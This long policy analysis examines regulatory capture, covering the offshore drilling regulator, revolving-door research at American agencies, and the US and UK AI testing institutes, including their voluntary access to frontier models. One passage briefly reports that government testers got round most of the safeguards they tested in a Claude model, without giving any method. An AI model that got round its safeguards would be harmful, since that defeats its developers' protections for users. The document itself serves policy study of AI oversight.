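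The revenue side therefore had little opportunity to corrupt the safety side. If anything, the two had too little contact. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), which summarises a talk by Carrigan, notes that auditors repeatedly complained that the offices failed to share data on oil production. Reform proposals before the spill aimed to bring the offices closer together.

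Carrigan also argues that the worst scandals came from the revenue side. In 2008 investigators reported that employees of a programme that took royalties as oil had accepted gifts and trips from companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The programme's staff of about 50 did not inspect rigs.

The agency's fees did not obviously encourage leniency either. Carrigan and Poole point out that the fees it kept came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so it collected more the longer it stopped a company from producing.

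Carrigan thinks political pressure to produce more oil better explains the agency's behaviour. Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which staff from the agency or its successors testified. One hearing could cover several topics.

| Period | All hearings | Safety regulation | Environment | Leasing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 | 24 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
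| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2011 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the 14 years before the spill, Congress held one hearing that dealt seriously with regulation, and that hearing was mostly about drilling on land. Every relevant law it passed in this period was meant mainly to encourage exploration or raise revenue. A 1995 act waived royalties on many new deep-water leases, although the technology to drill safely at such depths did not yet exist.

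Public opinion moved the same way. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Americans ranked protecting the environment above economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, those who put growth first led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

Carrigan's wider comparison of agencies is less favourable to mixed missions. It used grades that the White House budget office gave nearly every federal programme during George W. Bush's presidency. It found that regulators with other duties were worse at reaching their goals than both agencies that mainly regulated, such as the NRC, and agencies that hardly regulated at all, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

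This does not contradict Carrigan's account of the MMS, in which the main problem was that the agency's offices shared too little information. Poor information sharing can also lower an agency's grades. Agencies with mixed missions may also get lower grades because politicians give such missions to agencies whose work is already hard. The grades measured performance, not whether industry had captured the agencies.

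### The case against Carrigan

Carrigan's evidence is strongest on revenue collection, but leasing was the duty most like the AEC's promotion of reactors, because the staff who leased the seabed were supposed to get oil produced there. Carrigan describes leasing and safety regulation as closely integrated in a single MMS offshore programme, so the distance between Colorado and the Gulf did not separate those two jobs.

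The national commission that investigated the spill blamed this combination. It found in 2011 that giving one office both duties confused its goals and made it "more susceptible to outside pressures" (quoted in the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). If the commission was right, Carrigan's explanation and the one Carrigan criticises are compatible, because Congress and presidents pressed for more oil and an office responsible for leasing had little reason to resist.

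Some regulators also engaged in misconduct. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that inspectors in the agency's Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. One had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it. Most of the gifts dated from before 2007, and nobody showed that they contributed to the spill. Carpenter and Moss cite inspectors socialising with industry managers as evidence that makes capture plausible without proving it.

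A delayed rule on safety management is more relevant to the disaster. The agency and the industry's trade association had worked on a system for managing offshore hazards since the early 1990s, but companies could choose whether to adopt it. The agency began preparing the rule in 2006 and made the system compulsory only in October 2010, after the spill. The delay suited the companies, which preferred voluntary standards, but it also suited politicians who favoured cooperation with industry.

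The mixed mission probably made the MMS more lenient, but little evidence shows that it caused capture. Congress, presidents of both parties and, by 2010, a majority in some polls shared the industry's aims. The national commission also called the industry's management failures the "clear root cause" of the blowout, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017), and a better regulator might not have prevented it.

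### What became of the 2010 split

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that three bodies would replace the MMS. One would collect revenue, another would lease the seabed and a third would enforce safety rules. Leasing and safety were hard to separate, and the department did not finish doing so until late 2011.

Carrigan calls the change largely symbolic because it did little to alter how staff worked together. New rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety plans were more substantial. Interest in safety faded quickly. By March 2011, Gallup found that economic growth had a wider lead over environmental protection than before the spill, and by early 2012 Obama was again opening large areas to drilling. Having safety as its main purpose did not protect the separate safety bureau from political control. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it relaxed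 some of the well control rules it had adopted in 2016.

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, reunited leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration. This reversed a separation that the national commission's criticism had supported. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says that the merger will remove duplicated management, improve safety and help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, and that all the safety rules adopted since the spill remain in force. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest, although Carrigan thought that separation unnecessary.

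The commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety. The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 per cent, though Burgum says he wants more inspectors.

There is little evidence that oil companies were behind the merger. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), the energy lawyer Jim Noe says it came from a long discussion about efficiency, not from industry pressure. Several senators seemed not to have heard of the plan when it appeared in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026). In August the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling. The Trump administration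 had tried this before, according to *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* (Anchondo, 2026). Leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus then, so the merger does not explain the policy.

### Lessons for AI bodies with two duties

A government may tell one AI body both to encourage innovation and to test for danger. The body can reasonably consider a technology's benefits, because a regulator that ignored them might never approve anything. The problem is that officials who want the technology to succeed could also control the estimate of its risks.

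Suppose delaying an AI model to fix a fault would cost $100 million, and a disaster involving the model would cost $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. If the testers think it would lower the chance by 3 points, the delay would prevent $300 million in losses on average, and even an official who cares strongly about innovation should order it. But if managers eager for a launch cut the estimate to half a point, the delay would appear to prevent only $50 million in losses, less than it costs. Anyone who saw only the managers' figure would think the body had weighed costs and benefits fairly.

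The AEC's treatment of emergency cooling followed this pattern. An AI body could guard against it by giving testers their own budget and a head who is not responsible for the industry's growth, and by publishing their findings, including dissents, before anyone decides how to respond. A different official could then weigh the risks against the benefits in public. The people who estimate risk must be separate from the people who gain from approval. The MMS separated safety from revenue but kept it with leasing.

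Separation also has a drawback, because testers who have no contact with the officials promoting AI may hear about new models late, much as the MMS's two halves failed to share data. Testers without legal powers may also need to keep developers happy to get access to their models, even if no law requires them to promote anything.

The legal basis of a separation affects how long it lasts. An Interior Secretary separated offshore leasing from safety by order, and another secretary reversed it by order less than 15 years after the department completed the separation. Congress separated the NRC from the promoters of nuclear power by statute, and that arrangement lasted much longer. But a president still weakened it within about a year by dismissing a commissioner, reviewing the agency's rules and giving the Energy Department a say in its reforms.

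## Does the revolving door turn less in broad agencies?

A regulator's staff may hope to work for the companies they oversee, even if the regulator has a clear purpose and a secure budget. A broad mandate might weaken the effect of that hope, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing broad agencies with narrow ones. Most of the research covers one agency at a time. It suggests that an agency's mandate matters less than how narrow each official's job is and who hires people from that job.

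### How a future job could affect an official's decisions

Economists call an official's leniency towards a possible employer "rent seeking" or a "quid pro quo", although there may be no explicit deal. The official may just avoid annoying people who could soon interview them for a job.

Ambition could also make officials tougher. A company under investigation wants a lawyer who knows how investigations work, so an official can earn a better job by building strong cases. Researchers call this the "human capital" hypothesis.

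Under a third hypothesis, "regulatory schooling", officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. The public then suffers from needless complexity instead of leniency.

A broad mandate should weaken officials' motive to do favours for a firm, since any one firm is less likely to be their next employer. It might also weaken the motive to show skill, because a generalist has less specialised knowledge to sell. But it could strengthen the motive to write complicated rules, because a rule that binds every industry creates work for its authors in all of them.

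### Favours at the patent office

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over one million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. Nearly all of these employers were law firms, which file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

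Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to that firm than to others. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each technical group, so the examiners could not have picked out the firm's easy applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann also adjusted for each examiner's and each firm's usual grant rate, which rules out generous examiners and skilful law firms as explanations for the gap.

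Several other results make it less likely that examiners favoured certain firms because they admired their work and later chose to join them. Examiners also favoured other law firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have applied for jobs. The gap averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near the universities they had attended, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. The favoured patents also seem to have been worse, because later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often.

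This is strong evidence of favouritism, but it does not establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because nobody has shown that the law firms sought lenient treatment. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that tacit understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern as explicit deals, and that leniency need not be the main reason a firm hires an examiner.

### Toughness among lawyers, bank supervisors and inspectors

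deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015) found nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Their paper, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected and by whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution or charged the company's chief executive.

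In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won more than their colleagues. Their cases were no different in how often they led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. But the lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

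The study also found some signs of favours. On some measures, lawyers who later joined these specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff.

The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged, which is the main gap in the evidence. An SEC lawyer could help a future employer's client by dropping a case at that stage, and outsiders would not know. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this in cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference in outcomes. They did not study rule-making or the agency's leaders. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every effect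 of the revolving door.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, and the number who joined the regulators rose by even more. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at such times. Lucca and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with "regulatory schooling", in which people join to learn new rules and leave to sell what they have learned.

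However, they had no direct measure of how complicated the rules were, and banks facing strict enforcement have other reasons to hire former supervisors. They also could not see individual officials' decisions, and they call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent". Their retention figures are more straightforward. About 88 per cent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner.

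*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, found that those who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement. Inspectors who hoped for an industry job identified more with the industry and sympathised more with its problems. But attitudes, career histories and career plans explained little of how toughly inspectors enforced the rules in practice, so researchers who look for cultural capture by asking officials what they think could easily overstate its effects. The study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave.

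### Officials who hold down their own pay

Most studies identify "revolving" officials by where they went after leaving government. This makes it hard to tell what the officials wanted while in office, because a firm may hire someone for views they would have held anyway. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found a way to study officials who were still in government.

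For a year after leaving, senior American officials may not contact their former agency to influence it on someone else's behalf. For most civil servants, "senior" depends on basic pay, and the threshold was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to keep private-sector options open therefore has a reason to stay just below it, for example by passing up a promotion. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, the official who is only just willing to do this gives up a share of pay equal to

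Δw/w = λθτ / (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which private job offers arrive, θ is how attractive private work is relative to government work, τ is the share of private pay that the restriction would cost, and r − μ is the discount rate minus the growth rate of earnings. In an invented example, offers arrive at a rate of 5 per cent a year, private work is 1.5 times as attractive as government work, the restriction costs 5 per cent of private pay, and r − μ is 5 per cent. The official would then give up 7.5 per cent of their pay.

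Breadth could raise λ, because an official who deals with more industries has more possible employers. A broad agency might therefore lose more staff to business yet do fewer favours for any one firm.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined nearly 20 million yearly pay records from 166 agencies between 2004 and 2021. They found significant clustering of salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies, where the marginal official gave up about $6,400 a year. When they repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed clustering. Many SEC staff were exempt from the restriction until 2014, and clustering appeared at the SEC only after the exemption ended.

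Clustering shows that officials value outside jobs, but not that they do favours to get them. It also appears at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles economic statistics and has no industry to regulate. The better evidence of leniency is that after 2014, SEC lawyers paid above the threshold, whose outside job prospects had just worsened, took more enforcement action. This suggests that the hope of a private job had been holding them back.

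### Why the studies disagree

Both sets of findings about the SEC can be right. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, and those who leave may be more ambitious. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied what happened when a new rule made leaving less attractive. An ambitious lawyer could be tougher than most colleagues, yet less tough than they would have been with no outside job to move to. The studies also covered different years and different kinds of case.

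An official can also be strict in general but lenient towards one firm. At the patent office, examiners who later left granted patents that received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents did, except that the patents they granted to future or possible employers received fewer. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) describes a similar finding by the economist Elisabeth Kempf. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts from the credit rating agency Moody's, but an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. A study that averages an official's strictness across all cases can easily miss such favours.

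The new employer's interests probably also matter. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC gets more work when the SEC is strict. A patent law firm benefits when its applications succeed, and an insurance company benefits from lenient supervision. Emery and Faccio cite research by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, who found that 38 per cent of American insurance commissioners moved to the insurance industry after their terms. Those who moved had been lenient in their financial oversight beforehand, and commissioners were stricter where the law restricted such moves.

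Not every result fits this explanation. Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who left for private practice had been more lenient towards corporate defendants than those who stayed, although defence lawyers also profit from strict prosecution. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior regulators who move between government and business enforce more strictly and manage more complex rules than their peers. That fits the human capital and schooling hypotheses, but the study of pay thresholds, which Kalmenovitz also co-wrote, found leniency.

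Favours may also be easier where nobody checks decisions closely. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions without much scrutiny, whereas an SEC civil case leaves a public record in court. Researchers find the least visible decisions hardest to study, so the published evidence may understate how common favours are.

### What the evidence says about breadth

The clearest evidence of favours comes from examiners at the patent office, which covers every technology. But each examiner's job is very narrow. The office has one group for the mechanical parts of disk drives and two more for the way drives process signals. Because an agency with a broad mandate can consist of hundreds of narrow jobs, this evidence does not show that breadth fails.

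Suppose an official decides 30 cases a year. If all of them concern six AI developers, the official deals with each developer about five times a year. If a broad regulator instead assigned cases at random across 60 firms in many industries, the official would meet each developer about once every two years and would have much less to offer it. But this protection would reduce the agency's expertise, because the official would know far less about AI.

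A broad mandate may not help if the same employers serve every industry. Large law firms represent banks, drug companies and software companies, so an official may hope to join the same firm whatever industry a case involves. Federal prosecutors can bring cases against companies in almost any industry, yet Miller and Curry still found leniency among them, most clearly in cases involving big law firms.

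A broad mandate has not stopped the revolving door at the FTC. *The FTC's Big Tech Revolving Door Problem*, a 2019 report by Claypool for the campaign group Public Citizen, examined the careers of 41 people who had led the commission or its two main enforcement bureaus over two decades. It found that 31 had represented corporate interests on FTC matters before joining, after leaving or both. For 26 of the 41, this work involved technology companies. Those 26 included all nine directors of the competition bureau.

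Public Citizen was campaigning for tighter restrictions and for a separate data protection agency, and Claypool defined conflicts broadly. The count includes people whose law firms had technology clients, even if Claypool does not show that they worked for those clients. It also combines people who joined from business with people who left for it. Claypool suggests that these conflicts "may help explain" the commission's reluctance to enforce the law, but the count cannot establish that, and it does not measure whether any of these people were lenient. It also does not support moving the FTC's privacy work to a specialised agency, whose staff might have even fewer employers to choose from outside the technology industry.

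Kalmenovitz and colleagues come closest to comparing agencies. They report that clustering is concentrated in agencies with "broad regulatory powers", by which they mean freedom to act, such as the power to issue rules without White House review. They did not count how many industries each agency covers, and their results include examples of every combination of industry coverage and clustering.

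| Agency's remit | Staff cluster below the pay threshold | No significant clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly one industry | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Many industries | Internal Revenue Service | Environmental Protection Agency |

Four agencies are too few to prove much, and one of them, the Internal Revenue Service, mostly collects taxes. But these examples show no simple link between the breadth of an agency's mandate and its revolving door. Pay may matter more. Industries that lobbied agencies with clustering paid about $92,000 on average, while those that lobbied the other agencies paid about $84,000.

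Researchers could make a better comparison with existing data. Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies, and measured how much the rules of 187 federal agencies affected each company. They found that companies appointed more former officials from agencies whose rules affected them more. The same data could show how many industries each agency regulates. Researchers could then compare broad and narrow agencies with similar powers, pay and exit rules, and check whether officials treated their later employers better than other firms.

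Researchers would also need to record how many industries each official handled. The most convincing test would compare officials within an agency that widened some jobs but not others, ideally at random. If breadth protects against capture, the officials with wider jobs should do fewer favours for future employers. If favours declined only when pay rose or exit rules tightened, the case for breadth would be much weaker.

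### Moves between governments and AI developers

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 senior members of the Biden administration who had joined AI companies by 3 August 2026. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The table gives some of the group's examples and other well-known moves in both directions.

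| Person | Earlier job | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Tarun Chhabra | US National Security Council | Anthropic |
| Joel Meyer | US Department of Homeland Security | Anthropic, leading work with civilian agencies |
| Katrina Mulligan | US Defense Department | OpenAI, leading national security partnerships |
| Benjamin Schwartz | US programme subsidising chip factories | OpenAI |
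| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a non-profit research group | Head of AI safety at the US institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Chief scientist of the UK institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the UK institute |

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, argues that AI companies hire former officials to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. It wants a future Democratic administration to keep those former officials out of senior posts, especially those dealing with AI policy or government purchasing. It also criticises moves from industry into government under President Trump. Its staff point to technology executives who work as "special government employees", a status that lets people serve part-time while keeping private jobs.

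The group's count is a weak guide to capture. Few of the people the group names had regulated AI developers, partly because the United States had no regulator with binding powers over frontier models. Most had worked on defence, diplomacy or chip subsidies, so companies probably hired them for their contacts and their knowledge of how government buys technology. The group's definition of the AI industry also includes chip makers, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients. The group does not say how many senior officials went elsewhere, and it concedes that the Trump administration may have pushed some out of jobs they had planned to keep.

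David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar complaint about Biden's AI staff in March 2026. He said they had gone to Anthropic as soon as Biden's administration ended, according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026). But Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the senior ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to AI companies.

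Supporters of hiring from developers reply that government testing bodies need people who have built advanced models, since few others know how a test can go wrong. Christiano helped develop a method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, and Irving had worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. deHaan and colleagues similarly argue that the SEC needs people who know the industry.

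The limited evidence on officials who come from industry is fairly reassuring. In a sample of 195 pairings of lawyers with cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. The Australian inspectors who had managed nursing homes had softer attitudes, but their backgrounds were a poor predictor of how they enforced the rules. Neither study covers people who still own shares in a company they have to test. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a tester who kept shares in a developer would have to stay out of its cases.

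The greater risk of capture may come from the job an official could take next. Only a handful of developers pay the highest salaries for skill in testing frontier models, so almost every case a specialist in this work handles concerns a possible employer. Moving that specialist to an agency that also regulates banks and hospitals would not change this unless those industries wanted the same skill and paid well for it. Universities, independent auditors and other countries' AI institutes could also offer alternative jobs.

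### Cooling-off rules and pay

A "cooling-off" rule limits what officials may do for a set period after they leave government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws* (2012), American law mostly restricts how former officials may represent a new employer before the government. With narrow exceptions for bank examiners and purchasing officials, it does not stop them from taking the job. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions*, updated in May 2026, describes much the same system, including a lifetime ban on representing others in specific matters the official handled personally.

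The head of a testing body could therefore join a developer the day after leaving and advise it behind the scenes on how to deal with the testers. More junior staff face fewer limits, because the top of the ordinary federal pay scale is at least $23,000 below the threshold for the one-year ban on contact. A tester on that scale could approach former colleagues about a new model immediately, unless the tester had worked on it or been responsible for it.

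Former officials also sometimes break revolving-door rules. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that the FTC's inspector general found in 2019 that a former senior official had acted illegally. The official had met, or tried to meet, FTC staff at least six times in April and May 2017 to press for a settlement with the chip company Qualcomm.

In Britain, former ministers and the most senior civil servants must seek advice on new jobs for two years after leaving office. When Sunak joined Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, the advisory committee told him not to lobby the British government for them until two years after he left office. It could not enforce this advice. Later that month, the government abolished the committee and gave its work to other bodies. In the EU, the Commission must in principle ban its former senior officials from lobbying their old colleagues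 for 12 months.

Longer bans might achieve little. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the American one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 per cent, because officials could still avoid it by keeping their pay below its threshold. It would also reduce the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 per cent. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that congressional staff began keeping their pay below a similar threshold after a 2007 law tied a one-year lobbying restriction to it. A rule based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid than one based on pay.

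Kubic, Silva and Toynbee studied SEC staff who review company filings, and think professional loyalties may outlast bans of one or two years. Their summary in the McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* adds that most rules cover only direct ties, such as a former employer, and so may miss indirect ones.

The American rules for bank examiners are stricter, barring some of them from working for a bank within a year of leading its supervision. Those examiners can still join thousands of other banks. A similar rule for AI would temporarily bar a tester who had examined all the frontier developers from joining any of them. An institute could assign each tester to one or two developers, but that would narrow the tester's job and bring back the repeated contact that makes favours easier.

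The gap between government and industry pay limits how strict any of these rules can be. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Frontier developers were advertising research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars, plus shares. Suppose a tester on £145,000 could earn £400,000 at a developer but first had to spend a year in another job at the old salary. The wait would cost the tester £255,000, or £85,000 for each year of a three-year stay in government. An institute that imposed such a wait would have to raise its pay by roughly that much, or recruit people whom developers were less eager to hire.

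## What has happened to specialised AI testing institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a small government body whose specialists test the most advanced AI models. Both deal with only a handful of frontier developers, so they resemble the specialised agencies that critics of broad mandates recommend. But neither can make rules or force a company to hand over a model, so they are a test case for expertise without legal power. In 2026 the White House interfered with both more visibly than any developer did.

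### Names, remits and budgets

Both bodies opened in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. Ministers said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud, not on bias or freedom of speech. No statute sets out the institute's duties, and according to its website it is a directorate of the government's science and technology department.

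The American institute has changed more. The Commerce Department created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards for nearly every industry. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but Lutnick also made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It therefore had to help the companies whose models it tested, a mild form of the conflict of interest at the Atomic Energy Commission.

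In autumn 2026 the US AI testing agency became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The agency does not seem to have taken on new work with the new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) still describes it as a unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

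Bills to establish the American institute in law failed in 2024, so a president or commerce secretary can change its duties without asking Congress. Interior secretaries did something similar with the offshore drilling offices, which one split up and another reunited.

| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department | Science and technology department |
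| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Acting director | Two directors |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The budget figures come from an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It puts CAISSI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, calls CAISSI "tiny" and says it has lost staff. If each technical employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The British institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff.

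### What a tester risks by criticising a developer

Both bodies get unreleased models through voluntary agreements. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote it, and Tabassi was once the chief AI adviser at CAISI's parent institute.

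A non-disclosure agreement directly limits what testers may publish. The developer's freedom to refuse them access to its next model could limit them further, even if the developer never makes a threat.

When a developer can withdraw access to its models, even testing staff who care only about public safety can have a reason to keep quiet about faults. Suppose an institute expects to test 20 more models from one developer over the next few years, and its staff find an embarrassing fault in the latest one. They think publishing it would raise the chance of the developer ending its cooperation by 10 percentage points, so they would lose two future tests on average. If they cared only about public safety, they would keep quiet unless they thought the disclosure was worth more than two tests. If the law guaranteed access, they would not have this reason to hold back.

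This is a form of information capture. Giving the tester a broader mandate would not prevent it, because banks and hospitals cannot supply an unreleased frontier model.

Developers also have reasons to keep cooperating. Government experts find faults for them at no charge, and a company that withdrew straight after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. Both institutes have published unflattering results. In November 2024 they jointly reported that testers had got round most of the safeguards they tested in a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic continued to cooperate.

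Testers have more freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AI Security Institute has published findings on two of these by name, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that their hacking abilities were similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. No developer could have prevented this work by refusing access. A voluntary arrangement is most likely to suppress results about unreleased models, and outsiders would not know if that had happened.

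The British institute's directors went further in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which his office published on 30 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages, along with a warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

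The letter is evidence against the idea that testers stay silent because they depend on voluntary access. But the quoted passages criticise the whole field, and a developer has less reason to retaliate against that than against a report on its own model. The passages also fit what some developers were already saying. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier".

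The Associated Press story compares AI testing with American car safety. The road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards. It regulates one industry, so its freedom to publish does not come from a broad mandate. It buys the cars it tests from dealers, as any customer can. An AI institute can buy access to a model after release, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release or to examine a version without safeguards.

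Compulsory access would also have a drawback, because a developer might hand over the model but stop volunteering the informal advice that makes testing quicker. Whether that loss would outweigh the benefit of guaranteed access depends on how much testers can find out without the developer's engineers, which nobody has measured.

### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 the UK institute temporarily lost early access to new American models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

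Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from all but a group of American organisations. On 22 September it released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the British testers.

The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

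This was political control by a foreign government, acting through the companies. Neither company is known to have asked for the restriction, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access. The White House had also been restricting access in other ways. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the White House as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

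The episode also weakens one possible safeguard against capture, which is having testers in two countries. A developer or government that silenced one tester would still have to deal with the other, but this offers little protection if one government can cut off both.

### Should the UK institute have legal powers?

When the interruption came, British politicians were already debating what the institute was for. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China, but described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

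The institute has a good record as a research body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, although that figure comes from the government's own annual report. It has recruited skilled staff despite offering lower pay than companies do. Testers in several other countries, including the United States, use its evaluation software, Inspect. Specialisation seems to have produced the expertise its supporters expect, at least where a government funded it.

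The case for legal powers is that expertise alone cannot compel companies to cooperate or heed warnings. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last gap may be the most serious, because a developer could give the institute everything it asked for, read its warning and release the model anyway.

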